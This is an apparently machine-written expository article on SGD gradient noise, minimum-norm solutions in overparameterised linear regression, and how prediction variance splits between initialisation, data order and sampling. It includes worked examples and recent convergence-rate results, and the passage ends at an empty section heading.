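# Gradient noise, minimum-norm solutions and prediction variance in overparameterised models

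## What are gradient noise, minimum-norm solutions and prediction variance?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction, until a loss is small. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers, or labels, on a set of training examples. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples perfectly in many different ways. These fits can give quite different predictions on other inputs, so the finished model depends on which one training reaches.

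That raises the questions of which solution SGD reaches and whether it reaches the same one each time. For linear models, the obvious candidate is the solution with the shortest weight vector. Repeated runs may reach different solutions because each run usually starts from new random weights and groups the examples into batches in a new order. The randomness of the batches matters to both questions, because it could push every run towards one kind of solution or lead different runs to different solutions.

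### The SGD update and its noise

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, and let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on example $i$ when the weights are $w$. Training tries to minimise the average, $L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(w)$. Plain gradient descent computes the gradient $\nabla L$, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and subtracts a multiple of it: $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla L(w_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Each such step needs all $n$ examples. SGD saves work by picking a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples at random and using their average gradient instead:

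$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,g_t,\qquad g_t=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla\ell_i(w_t).$$

Every example is equally likely to land in the batch, so $g_t$ equals the full gradient on average. The difference between the two, $\xi_t=g_t-\nabla L(w_t)$, is the gradient noise. With it the update separates into ordinary gradient descent and a random kick:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla L(w_t)-\eta\,\xi_t.$$

The kick averages to zero, but its size and its preferred directions change as the weights move. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, give its covariance matrix for batches drawn with replacement:

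$$C(w)=\frac{1}{b}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(w)\nabla\ell_i(w)^{\top}-\nabla L(w)\nabla L(w)^{\top}\right].$$

The bracket is the covariance of the per-example gradients, so the noise is large where different examples pull the weights in different directions. Doubling the batch halves the covariance without changing its shape. Most software draws the examples in a batch without replacement. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that the exact covariance is then $\frac{1}{b}\left(1-\frac{b}{n}\right)$ times the per-example covariance (computed with $n-1$ in the denominator). The correction factor $1-\frac{b}{n}$ is zero when the batch is the whole dataset. With 128 examples out of 50,000 it is 0.997, so the correction is negligible.

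The step size matters because the noise moves the weights by $\eta\xi_t$, which has covariance $\eta^2C$. Halving $\eta$ quarters the noise covariance of a single step, but the weights then need twice as many steps to move the same distance. Over roughly $1/\eta$ steps, independent noise adds up to a covariance proportional to $\eta^2\cdot\frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1}{b}=\eta/b$. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman call this ratio the effective temperature. Ziyin and colleagues work out its effect in linear regression with a fixed number of weights, unlimited data, and independent label errors of variance $\sigma^2$. For small steps and large batches, the weights keep fluctuating around the best value with a variance of about $\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2b}$ in every direction.

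That permanent jitter requires examples that the model cannot all fit at once. Where it can fit them all, the noise disappears, and Ziyin and colleagues give a proof that takes only a few lines. Suppose the losses $\ell_i$ are differentiable and never negative, and suppose $L(w_*)=0$. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is zero, so every example's loss sits at its lowest possible value. A differentiable function has zero gradient at its minimum, hence $\nabla\ell_i(w_*)=0$ for every $i$. Every batch now produces a gradient of exactly zero, and SGD stops, whatever the batch size or step size. In linear regression the mechanism is plain to see, since the gradient on one example is

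$$\nabla\ell_i(w)=(x_i^{\top}w-y_i)\,x_i,$$

the remaining error on that example times its input. As the errors shrink the noise shrinks with them.

So if gradient noise affects where such a run ends, it must do so before the model fits the data exactly. In some cases, though, the noise never vanishes. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the noise shrinks but never reaches zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevents an exact fit, and Ziyin and colleagues show that some noise then persists even with clean labels. Label noise has the same effect if the experimenter redraws it at every step. If the wrong labels are fixed in the dataset, a sufficiently large model fits them too, and the gradient noise goes to zero.

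### Interpolating solutions and the shortest one

A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training set exactly in many different ways. Each setting of the weights that does so is an interpolating solution, and minimising the training loss does not determine which one is found. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this as a tie-breaking problem that classical learning theory could set aside, but that the optimiser, usually some version of SGD, resolves in deep learning. A training algorithm's tendency to break ties in a particular way is its implicit bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, identifies what preference the algorithm imposes as one of the field's organising questions.

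In linear regression, let $X$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the training inputs and whose $d$ columns correspond to the weights, and let $y$ be the vector of labels. An interpolating solution is any weight vector $w$ with $Xw=y$. When $d>n$ and the inputs are linearly independent, this system has fewer equations than unknowns, and its solutions form a flat surface of dimension $d-n$.

Two sets of directions organise that surface. The row space contains every combination of the training inputs, that is, every vector of the form $X^{\top}a$. The null space contains every vector $v$ with $Xv=0$, and these are the directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. Moving the weights along $v$ changes no prediction on the training set. Any weight vector is the sum of one piece from each, so write $w=X^{\top}a+v$. The condition $Xw=y$ becomes $XX^{\top}a=y$, which fixes $a=(XX^{\top})^{-1}y$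 and says nothing about $v$. Because the two pieces are at right angles, the squared length of $w$ is $\|X^{\top}a\|^2+\|v\|^2$, and it is smallest when $v=0$. The minimum-norm solution is therefore

$$w_{\min}=X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y,$$

and every other interpolating solution is $w_{\min}$ plus something from the null space.

The weights $(2,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(0,5)$ all fit a single training example with input $(2,1)$ and label 5. Their lengths are about 2.2, 3.2 and 5, and the first is the minimum-norm solution. On a new input $(1,0)$, the three models predict 2, 1 and 0. On $(4,2)$, which lies in the row space, they all predict 10.

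Which interpolating solution is smallest depends on how size is measured. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) considers rules that each pick the interpolating solution minimising some convex function of the weights, such as the Euclidean norm. The Euclidean norm gets most of the attention because gradient descent started from zero converges to $w_{\min}$, a result that *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) traces to Engl and colleagues in 1996. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem ties the low norm of an individual model to good predictions on new data in the way that classical theorems tie good predictions to a small class of models. They also argue that calling a low-norm solution "simple" hides the lack of such a theorem.

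### Prediction variance

Fix one input $x$, train the model many times with some source of randomness redrawn, and record the output $f(x)$ each time. The prediction variance is the variance of those outputs,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x))^2\big].$$

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition and then averages over test inputs. Prediction variance differs from the spread of test accuracy, since two networks can each get 90% of a test set right and be wrong about different examples.

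When a linear model interpolates the training data, each run ends at $w_{\min}+v$ for some $v$ in the null space of the data matrix, so it predicts $x^{\top}w_{\min}+x^{\top}v$ for an input $x$. If the training set stays the same, the first term is the same in every run, and the prediction variance is $x^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(v)\,x$. Predictions for $x$ can therefore differ between runs only through the part of $x$ that is orthogonal to the training inputs. An algorithm that always reaches the minimum-norm solution has no variance of this kind, but an algorithm with no such variance may not reach that solution, because $v$ could be the same nonzero vector in every run.

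*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) lists 41 design choices that can change the outcome or the conclusion of an experiment, and is probably the largest catalogue of what can differ between runs. Most prediction variance comes from five sources. The first is the training sample, which is drawn at random, so a different draw gives a different model. Neal and colleagues imitate this by resampling their dataset. The second is initialisation, which sets the random weights at the start of training. The third is data order, which determines which examples share a batch and when, and therefore the run's gradient noise. The fourth is data augmentation, which alters the training examples at random, for instance by cropping or flipping images. The fifth is dropout, which some networks use to switch off random units during training. *Measuring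 Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) lists it alongside the other sources.

The fifth source is rounding in the hardware. A computer rounds after every addition, so $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ differ in the last digit. *Verde* (2025) explains that this affects training because parallel processors split a long sum among many threads, and the order in which they combine the partial sums can vary. Training amplifies these tiny differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a very different final network.

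Random-number seeds control the other sources of variance that arise during training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) uses separate seeds for initialisation, data order and augmentation, then fixes two and varies the third. For example, if the augmentation seed is fixed and the order seed varies, the network sees the same altered images in a different order. The results of this design are easy to misread.

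### Splitting the variance between two sources

The difficulty begins with a standard identity. Let $S$ be the training sample and $O$ all the randomness of optimisation. The law of total variance states that

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_O(f\mid S)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_O[f\mid S]\big).$$

The first term is the spread between runs on one training set, averaged over training sets. The second is the spread between training sets after averaging many runs on each. Neal and colleagues call them the variance due to optimisation and the variance due to sampling.

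Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object to the labels "optimisation" and "sampling" because one can equally well condition on the optimisation randomness $O$ first, and the labels then refer to different quantities. They study regression on random features, in effect a network that trains only its last layer. The total variance of this model blows up when it has just enough parameters to fit the data. Both decompositions are arithmetically correct, but the blow-up counts as "optimisation" variance when one conditions on the sample and as "sampling" variance when one conditions on $O$.

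Their remedy treats the sources alike. For two independent sources $A$ and $B$, define

$$V_A=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid A]\big),\qquad V_B=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid B]\big),\qquad V_{AB}=V-V_A-V_B,$$

so that $V=V_A+V_B+V_{AB}$. Here $V_A$ is what $A$ explains after averaging over $B$, and likewise for $V_B$. The interaction term $V_{AB}$, which is never negative, is what the two explain jointly and neither explains alone. It is large when the effect of a given data order, say, depends on the initial weights it meets.

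Now consider the usual experiment, which holds $B$ fixed and varies $A$. Averaged over the possible values of $B$, it measures $\mathbb{E}_B[\mathrm{Var}_A(f\mid B)]$. By the law of total variance this equals $V-V_B$, which is

$$V_A+V_{AB}.$$

The opposite experiment measures $V_B+V_{AB}$. The two measurements add up to $V+V_{AB}$, because each includes the whole interaction. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be the results of two coin tosses, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. If the output is $a+b$, there is no interaction, and the two single-source variances of 1 add up to the total variance of 2. If the output is $ab$, the total variance is only 1, but fixing either coin and tossing the other still gives a variance of 1. Each source therefore seems to account for all the variance, although $V_A$ and $V_B$ are both zero.

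The same algebra applies to any number that a run produces, and measurements show the excess. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained image generators and scored the resulting pictures. The variances from redrawing initialisation, data order and the noise in the training loss one at a time sum to about 1.3 times the variance from redrawing all three together. For the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model, the figures in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) give a ratio of about 1.6 for initialisation and data order, but this ratio is very uncertain because each condition had only five runs.

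Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, split the variance of a two-layer linear network among training inputs, label noise (fixed in the dataset) and initialisation. The interaction between inputs and initialisation often exceeded the separate effect of either, and in one of their settings the apparent main source of variance changed from the training inputs to the initialisation when they changed the order of conditioning. The split is also useful in practice, because averaging the predictions of $k$ runs that differ only in $A$ divides both $V_A$ and $V_{AB}$ by $k$ and leaves $V_B$ unchanged.

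Separating $V_A$ from $V_{AB}$ requires a run for every combination of several data orders and several initialisations. Averaging the predictions for one data order across all the initialisations estimates that order's own effect. The variance of these averages, corrected for the finite number of initialisations, estimates $V_A$. An experiment with a single fixed initialisation cannot separate the two terms. It measures only the variance at that initialisation, which may differ from $V_A+V_{AB}$.

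## Does SGD find the minimum-norm solution in linear regression?

SGD finds the minimum-norm solution in linear regression if the weights start at zero and training continues until the model fits every example. This holds for every batch size and every order of the examples, so gradient noise changes the path the weights take but not their final values. If the weights start at random values, SGD reaches a different interpolating solution, which depends on the starting weights but not on the batches.

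### Why mini-batches do not change the destination

In linear regression, a mini-batch step is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}(x_i^{\top}w_t-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Whatever the batch contains, the step is a weighted sum of training inputs, and so it lies in the row space. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto the null space, which means that it deletes the row-space part of a vector and keeps the rest. Every training input lies in the row space, so $Px_i=0$. Multiplying both sides of the update by $P$ leaves $Pw_{t+1}=Pw_t$, and repeating this for every step gives

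$$Pw_t=Pw_0\quad\text{for all }t.$$

The null-space part of the weights never moves.

Now suppose that training converges to weights $w_\infty$ that fit every example. Like any interpolating solution, $w_\infty$ equals $w_{\min}+v$ for some $v$ in the null space. Multiplying by $P$ deletes $w_{\min}$ and leaves $v$, so $v=Pw_\infty=Pw_0$. Hence

$$w_\infty=w_{\min}+Pw_0 .$$

If $w_0=0$, the limit is $w_{\min}$, the only interpolating solution in the row space.

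The argument does not depend on how the batches are chosen. They can be random draws with or without replacement, a fixed cycle, or the whole dataset every time, and the step size can change between steps. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) treats the SGD case by taking expectations over the random batches, but the conclusion also holds in each individual run. NYU Tandon's *Implicit regularization* (2022), a chapter of lecture notes, explains the result geometrically. The interpolating solutions form a flat surface at right angles to the row space, so a path that stays parallel to the row space meets the surface at the point nearest to the start. If the path starts at the origin, that point is the minimum-norm solution.

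### A three-dimensional example

Take three weights and two training examples: $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with label 2, and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with label 3. SGD uses one example at a time with step size $\frac12$. At zero the prediction for $x_1$ is 0 and the error is $-2$, so a step on $x_1$ adds $\frac12\cdot 2\cdot(1,0,1)$ and gives $(1,0,1)$. The model now predicts 1 for $x_2$, again an error of $-2$, and a step on $x_2$ gives $(1,1,2)$. Continuing in this way, and then repeating the exercise with $x_2$ first, produces these weights:

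| Step | Order $x_1,x_2,x_1,\dots$ | Order $x_2,x_1,x_2,\dots$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 2) | (0.25, 1.5, 1.75) |
| 3 | (0.5, 1, 1.5) | (0.25, 1.375, 1.625) |
| 4 | (0.5, 1.25, 1.75) | (0.313, 1.375, 1.688) |
| 5 | (0.375, 1.25, 1.625) | (0.313, 1.344, 1.656) |
| Limit | (1/3, 4/3, 5/3) | (1/3, 4/3, 5/3) |

The two runs share only their starting point, but they converge to the same limit. In every row the third weight is the sum of the other two, up to rounding, so the weights stay in the row space of this dataset. The null space is the line spanned by $(1,1,-1)$. The limit matches the formula for the minimum-norm solution, which gives $(XX^{\top})^{-1}y=(\frac13,\frac43)$ and therefore the weights $\frac13x_1+\frac43x_2=(\frac13,\frac43,\frac53)$.

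Both inputs have squared length 2, so a step size of $\frac12$ fits the current example exactly. Each step also changes the prediction for the other example by half the error just removed, so the errors halve at each step from the second onwards. If random sampling picks the same example twice in a row, the second step changes nothing.

SGD with step size $1/\|x_i\|^2$ is the Kaczmarz method (1937) for solving linear equations. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the speed of the non-random version depends heavily on the order of the equations, because consecutive equations with similar inputs change the estimate only a little. The order of the data can therefore make training much slower or faster without changing the result.

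### Why a constant step size is enough

The row-space argument assumes that training reaches an exact fit. To see that it does, write $w_*=w_{\min}+Pw_0$ for the predicted limit and $\Delta_t=w_t-w_*$ for the distance still to go. Since $w_*$ fits every label, the error on example $i$ is $x_i^{\top}\Delta_t$, and a step on that example gives

$$\Delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta\,x_ix_i^{\top})\Delta_t,$$

$$\|\Delta_{t+1}\|^2=\|\Delta_t\|^2-\eta\,(2-\eta\|x_i\|^2)\,(x_i^{\top}\Delta_t)^2 .$$

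If $\eta$ is below $2/\|x_i\|^2$ for every example $i$, no single-example step moves the weights further from $w_*$. A step on a larger batch doesn't either, because it averages several such steps from the same point.

If the model could not fit the labels exactly, gradient noise would keep the weights moving around the best value. The usual remedies are to shrink the step size over time or average the weights over many steps. Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime*, point out that an exact fit should make both remedies unnecessary, because there is no gradient noise at the solution.

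The speed follows from the same identity. Let $\beta$ be the largest squared length of any training input and $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^{\top}$, which is positive when the inputs are linearly independent. Since $\Delta_t$ lies in the row space, a randomly chosen example satisfies $\mathbb{E}(x_i^{\top}\Delta_t)^2\ge\lambda\|\Delta_t\|^2/n$. On average, then, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most

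$$1-\eta\,(2-\eta\beta)\,\frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

This is geometric convergence. In the example, $\lambda=1$ and the factor is at most $\frac34$. But if some inputs are almost linear combinations of others, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the bound guarantees only very slow convergence.

### Convergence rates from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that do not involve $\lambda$, and one is easy to derive. At step size $1/\beta$, each step reduces the expected squared distance by at least $2/\beta$ times the current expected training loss. The total reduction cannot exceed $\|\Delta_0\|^2$, so the expected training loss, averaged over the first $T$ steps, is at most $\beta\|\Delta_0\|^2/(2T)$.

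People normally keep the last weights, though, and these could be worse than the average. Fitting one example can raise the error on the others, so the training loss can rise at some steps even though the distance to $w_*$ never grows. In 2021, Varre and colleagues proved a rate of $\log T/T$ for the last weights, but their step size shrinks as the planned number of steps grows. For step size $1/\beta$, the best bound was $1/T^{1/4}$ until Attia, Schliserman and colleagues improved it to $1/\sqrt{T}$ in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025). Their result covers all smooth convex losses, and they also prove a version for examples drawn without replacement.

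In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong proved a convergence rate of $1/T^{3/4}$ for linear regression and similar quadratic problems in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*. Two months later, the AI models Gemini Deep Think and ChatGPT Pro proved the optimal rate of $1/T$ (Dereziński and Dong, 2026, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*). Gemini linked the problem to a branch of functional analysis but left gaps in its proof, and ChatGPT then found a complete proof. Cutting the guaranteed loss a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as many steps under the 2025 bound, but only about 100 times as many under the $1/T$ bound.

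The idea of the proof is simple, at least for the Kaczmarz method. There, the expected loss after $T$ steps is proportional to how much the next step reduces the expected squared distance, so it is enough to show that this reduction is small. Deleting one step from a run of $T+1$ independent random steps leaves $T$ independent random steps, so on average the deletion increases the squared distance by as much as step $T+1$ reduces it. The hard part is to show that the effects of all $T+1$ possible deletions add up to no more than a constant, which ChatGPT did with complex analysis. The average effect, and hence the expected loss, is then at most of order $1/T$.

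In October, Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, extended the $1/T$ rate to every constant step size below $2/\beta$, with a proof that avoids complex analysis. They also proved the same rate, up to a factor of $\log^3T$, for general smooth convex losses. No better power of $T$ is possible in the worst case.

On easy data these bounds are very loose. For SGD from zero with step size $1/\beta$, the June theorem gives an expected loss of at most $3\beta\|w_{\min}\|^2/(T+1)$. In the three-dimensional example that is $28/(T+1)$, or about 1.3 after 20 random draws, while the exact expected loss is about 0.00007. The bounds also apply to the training loss, not the distance to a solution. When $\lambda$ is tiny, a run of realistic length may fit the data well while its weights are still far from the minimum-norm solution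 $w_{\min}$ in directions that the data barely determine.

### Variance from a random start

Most training runs start from random weights, and SGD never changes the null-space component of those weights. If the example starts from $(1,0,0)$, that component is $(\frac13,\frac13,-\frac13)$, and SGD converges to $(\frac23,\frac53,\frac43)$ in both orders. For the new input $(1,1,0)$, this model predicts $\frac73$, whereas the minimum-norm solution predicts $\frac53$.

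Suppose that each of the $N$ weights starts as an independent draw with mean zero and variance $1/N$. On a fixed training set, the prediction variance for an input $x$ is $x^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(v)\,x$, where the null-space part $v$ of the trained weights is now $Pw_0$. The covariance of $w_0$ is $I/N$. Since $P$ is a projection, $P^{\top}=P$ and $PP=P$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=x^{\top}P\,\frac{I}{N}\,P\,x=\frac{\|Px\|^2}{N}.$$

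This is the initialisation term in a proposition by Neal and colleagues (2018). The null-space part of $x=(1,1,0)$ is $(\frac23,\frac23,-\frac23)$, which has squared length $\frac43$. Dividing by $N=3$ gives a variance of $\frac49$, so predictions for this input typically differ from their mean by about $\frac23$. The input $(1,1,2)$ is $x_1+x_2$, so it has no null-space part, and every run predicts 5.

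Data order adds no prediction variance for either input. With data order as source $A$ and initialisation as source $B$, both $V_A$ and the interaction $V_{AB}$ are zero, because the trained weights depend only on the initial weights. Runs that start from the same weights but shuffle the examples differently give identical predictions if each trains to convergence. Averaging predictions over many random initialisations approaches the predictions of the minimum-norm solution, because the initial weights average to zero.

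Neal and colleagues' proposition also includes a term for label noise that is fixed in each dataset but redrawn between datasets with the same inputs. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, this term is $\sigma^2x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{+}x$, where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse. In the example it equals $\frac29\sigma^2$ for $(1,1,0)$ and $2\sigma^2$ for $(1,1,2)$. The variance from label noise is therefore nine times as large at $(1,1,2)$, even though all runs agree there, so agreement between runs on one dataset doesn't show that a prediction is reliable.

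Neal and colleagues observe that the total variance does not grow with the number of weights. Whether the initialisation term shrinks depends on the inputs. For inputs of fixed norm, it is at most $\|x\|^2/N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. If every added weight brings a new independent feature of variance 1, the expected value of $\|Px\|^2$ is $N-n$, so the initialisation term averages $1-n/N$ and rises towards 1 as $N$ grows.

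### From linear regression to deep learning

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues popularised the linear result in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones and found that standard networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks predicted well on new images, even without weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, though with slightly lower accuracy. Neither a limit on what the networks could fit nor explicit regularisation seemed to explain their success.

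Zhang and colleagues then turned to linear models for an explanation. In linear regression, SGD started from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution without an explicit penalty on the norm. SGD may steer networks towards well-behaved solutions in a similar way. But the linear argument doesn't depend on gradient noise, since full-batch gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution.

Zhang and colleagues also gave evidence against relying on the norm. They fitted handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset exactly with a kernel method, which amounts to linear regression on a large set of features computed from each image. The minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images before fitting, the norm rose to about 390, yet the test error fell by half. They concluded that the minimum norm was only "a very small piece of the generalization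 story".

This comparison is limited because the two norms come from different sets of features. Multiplying every input by 10 divides the norm of the solution by 10 without changing its predictions, so a norm is meaningful only relative to its features. The MNIST result rules out using the norm to choose between sets of features, but it does not show whether the minimum-norm solution for a given set predicts better than other interpolating solutions for that set.

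### When the shortest solution predicts well

Some mathematics does connect the norm to test error. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) builds its argument on what happens when one more example joins the training set. Let $w_m$ be the minimum-norm solution for the first $m$ examples, and let $r_m=y_m-x_m^{\top}w_{m-1}$ be the error on example $m$ before the model has trained on it. Fitting the new example requires a move in a direction orthogonal to all the earlier inputs, so by Pythagoras

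$$\|w_m\|^2=\|w_{m-1}\|^2+\frac{r_m^2}{\|P_{m-1}x_m\|^2},$$

where $P_{m-1}$ projects onto the null space of the first $m-1$ inputs. A badly wrong prediction therefore makes the solution much longer. If no input is longer than $R$, then $r_m^2\le R^2(\|w_m\|^2-\|w_{m-1}\|^2)$, and adding up over all $n$ examples gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}r_m^2\le\frac{R^2\|w_n\|^2}{n}.$$

The model predicts each example before training on it, so the left side estimates the test error, averaged over training sets of increasing size.

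The bound's usefulness depends on how fast the norm grows with $n$. If some fixed weights $w^{\circ}$ generate all the labels without noise, they fit every training set, so the minimum-norm solution is never longer than $w^{\circ}$ and the bound falls like $1/n$. If instead each label is randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and the inputs are orthogonal with length $R$, then $\|w_n\|^2=n/R^2$ and the bound stays at 1 for every $n$, the same as the error of a model that always predicts zero. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) states more generally that the minimum-norm rule generalises if a solution of small norm describes reality.

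A sharper answer comes from Varma and Hassibi, who ask in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) which convex function of the weights SGD ought to minimise. They let the numbers of examples and weights grow together at a fixed ratio $\delta=n/N<1$, with Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ fixed in the dataset. If the true weights are also Gaussian with variance 1 and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the Euclidean norm is optimal. With inputs scaled so that the noiseless labels have variance 1, its test error is

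$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\delta}+(1-\delta).$$

The first term is the error from fitting the noise, and the second is the error from the part of the true weights that the data do not determine. More data reduce the second term but raise the first. With $\sigma=0.3$, the error is 0.6 at $\delta=0.7$ and rises to 1.0 at $\delta=0.9$, hardly better than the 1.09 from always predicting zero. The minimum-norm solution can therefore be a poor model even where it is the best interpolating solution.

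Other assumptions favour other norms, but less often than one might expect. Varma and Hassibi consider true weights of which 70% are zero, which seems to suit the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) because it favours solutions with many zeros. Minimising the $\ell_1$ norm does better than minimising the Euclidean norm for some values of $\delta$ at $\sigma=0.3$, but much worse at $\sigma=0.7$, where the Euclidean norm is close to the best possible. When every true weight is $+1$ or $-1$, minimising the largest absolute weight does worse than minimising the Euclidean norm at both noise levels. The Euclidean norm has a clear weakness when the labels are noisy and the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The best rule then accounts for those differences in scale.

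Shah, Kyrillidis and Sanghavi (2018) had already found, in *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems*, that the solution with the smallest norm does not always predict best. In some simplified problems, adaptive training methods, which rescale the step for each weight, reached solutions that predicted better than those of plain gradient methods.

The minimum-norm solution depends on how the features are scaled. In the three-dimensional example, recording the third feature in units ten times smaller changes the inputs to $(1,0,10)$ and $(0,1,10)$ without changing the information or the labels. The minimum-norm solution becomes about $(-0.49,\,0.51,\,0.25)$, and its prediction for $(1,1,0)$ drops from 1.67 to 0.02. SGD started from zero would also reach this new solution, because the larger feature produces larger gradients.

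This kind of dependence is central to Sterkenburg and colleagues' (2026) philosophical assessment. They break the popular explanation of deep learning into three claims: the algorithm tends to select certain interpolating solutions, those solutions are simple, and simple solutions predict well. The row-space proof establishes the first claim for linear regression. The second depends on the choice of features and units, and they find no general theorem behind the third. They acknowledge that norm-based bounds exist, but argue that these either cover a whole class of low-norm models or work only under an assumption about the problem. The textbook bound fits that description, since it is useful only if the norm stays small as data accumulate.

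Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to justify the missing assumption. One could hold that the world is simple, or that people collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns likely. A more modest option is to defend the assumption separately for each kind of problem. Varma and Hassibi's analysis does this for linear regression. They find that the Euclidean norm is the best choice when the true weights are Gaussian and either the inputs vary equally in all directions or the labels contain no noise.

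## What makes training miss the minimum-norm solution in a linear model?

SGD started from zero misses the minimum-norm solution if the model never fits every example exactly, or if the updates leave the row space. Early stopping, labels that change during training and weight decay all prevent an exact fit. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam take the weights out of the row space. Data order has no effect on the trained model when plain SGD runs to an exact fit, but it does with most of these departures.

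### Stopping early

In the three-dimensional example, one pass through the data gives the weights $(1,1,2)$ or $(0.25,\,1.5,\,1.75)$, depending on which example comes first. For the input $(1,1,0)$, these models predict 2 and 1.75, but with more training both would predict $\frac53$. Early stopping therefore creates prediction variance from data order. It also preserves some of the row-space component of the initial weights, so runs with different initial weights can give different predictions even for inputs in the row space.

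Mini-batches can also push every early-stopped run the same way. Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020), in *Direction Matters*, compare the paths that SGD and gradient descent take to the same solution. Their simplest case has two orthogonal inputs, here $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label 0, so the solution is $w=0$. An SGD step on one example multiplies the weight along that input by $1-\eta\|x_i\|^2$. A full-batch step averages the two gradients, so it multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\|x_i\|^2/2$. Suppose both weights start at 0.6, and training makes 10 passes with step size 0.55 and then 30 passes with step size 0.05:

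| | Factors per pass at 0.55 | Weights after 10 passes | Weights after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −1.2 and 0.45 | (3.7, 0.0002) | (0.005, 0.00004) |
| Gradient descent | −0.1 and 0.725 | (0.000, 0.024) | (0.000, 0.011) |

A step size of 0.55 is above the stability limit $2/\|x_i\|^2=0.5$ for the longer input, so SGD overshoots on that input by more each time but fits the shorter one quickly. Once the step size falls, the remaining error lies almost entirely along the longer input. Gradient descent is stable in both directions and fits the longer input first, so its remaining error lies along the shorter one.

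In general, the relevant directions are the eigenvectors of $X^{\top}X$, and the eigenvalues (4 and 1 here) measure how strongly the training inputs extend along them. Wu and colleagues prove the same pattern for many random inputs when the weights greatly outnumber the examples, which makes the inputs nearly orthogonal. SGD with a moderate, decreasing step size approaches the solution along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, while gradient descent and SGD with a small step size approach it along the direction with the smallest.

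This matters when a run stops early. If the remaining error $\Delta$ lies along a direction with eigenvalue $s$, the training loss is proportional to $s\|\Delta\|^2$. If new inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the avoidable test error is proportional to $\|\Delta\|^2$, so at a given training loss it is proportional to $1/s$. In the two-input example, gradient descent ends up with four times as much avoidable test error as SGD. Wu and colleagues prove that the weights from their early-stopped SGD are close to the best that SGD can reach at the same training loss.

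The advantage requires an initial step size between the stability limits of the longest and second-longest inputs, and a second phase that does not last too long. At step size 0.05, SGD multiplies the larger error by 0.8 per pass and the smaller one by 0.95, so the two are equal after about 57 passes and the pattern then reverses. If training continues to an exact fit, the difference disappears. The data order has no effect in this example because steps on orthogonal inputs do not interfere with each other. The gap between SGD and gradient descent is therefore a bias common to all runs and adds no prediction variance.

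### Labels that change at every step

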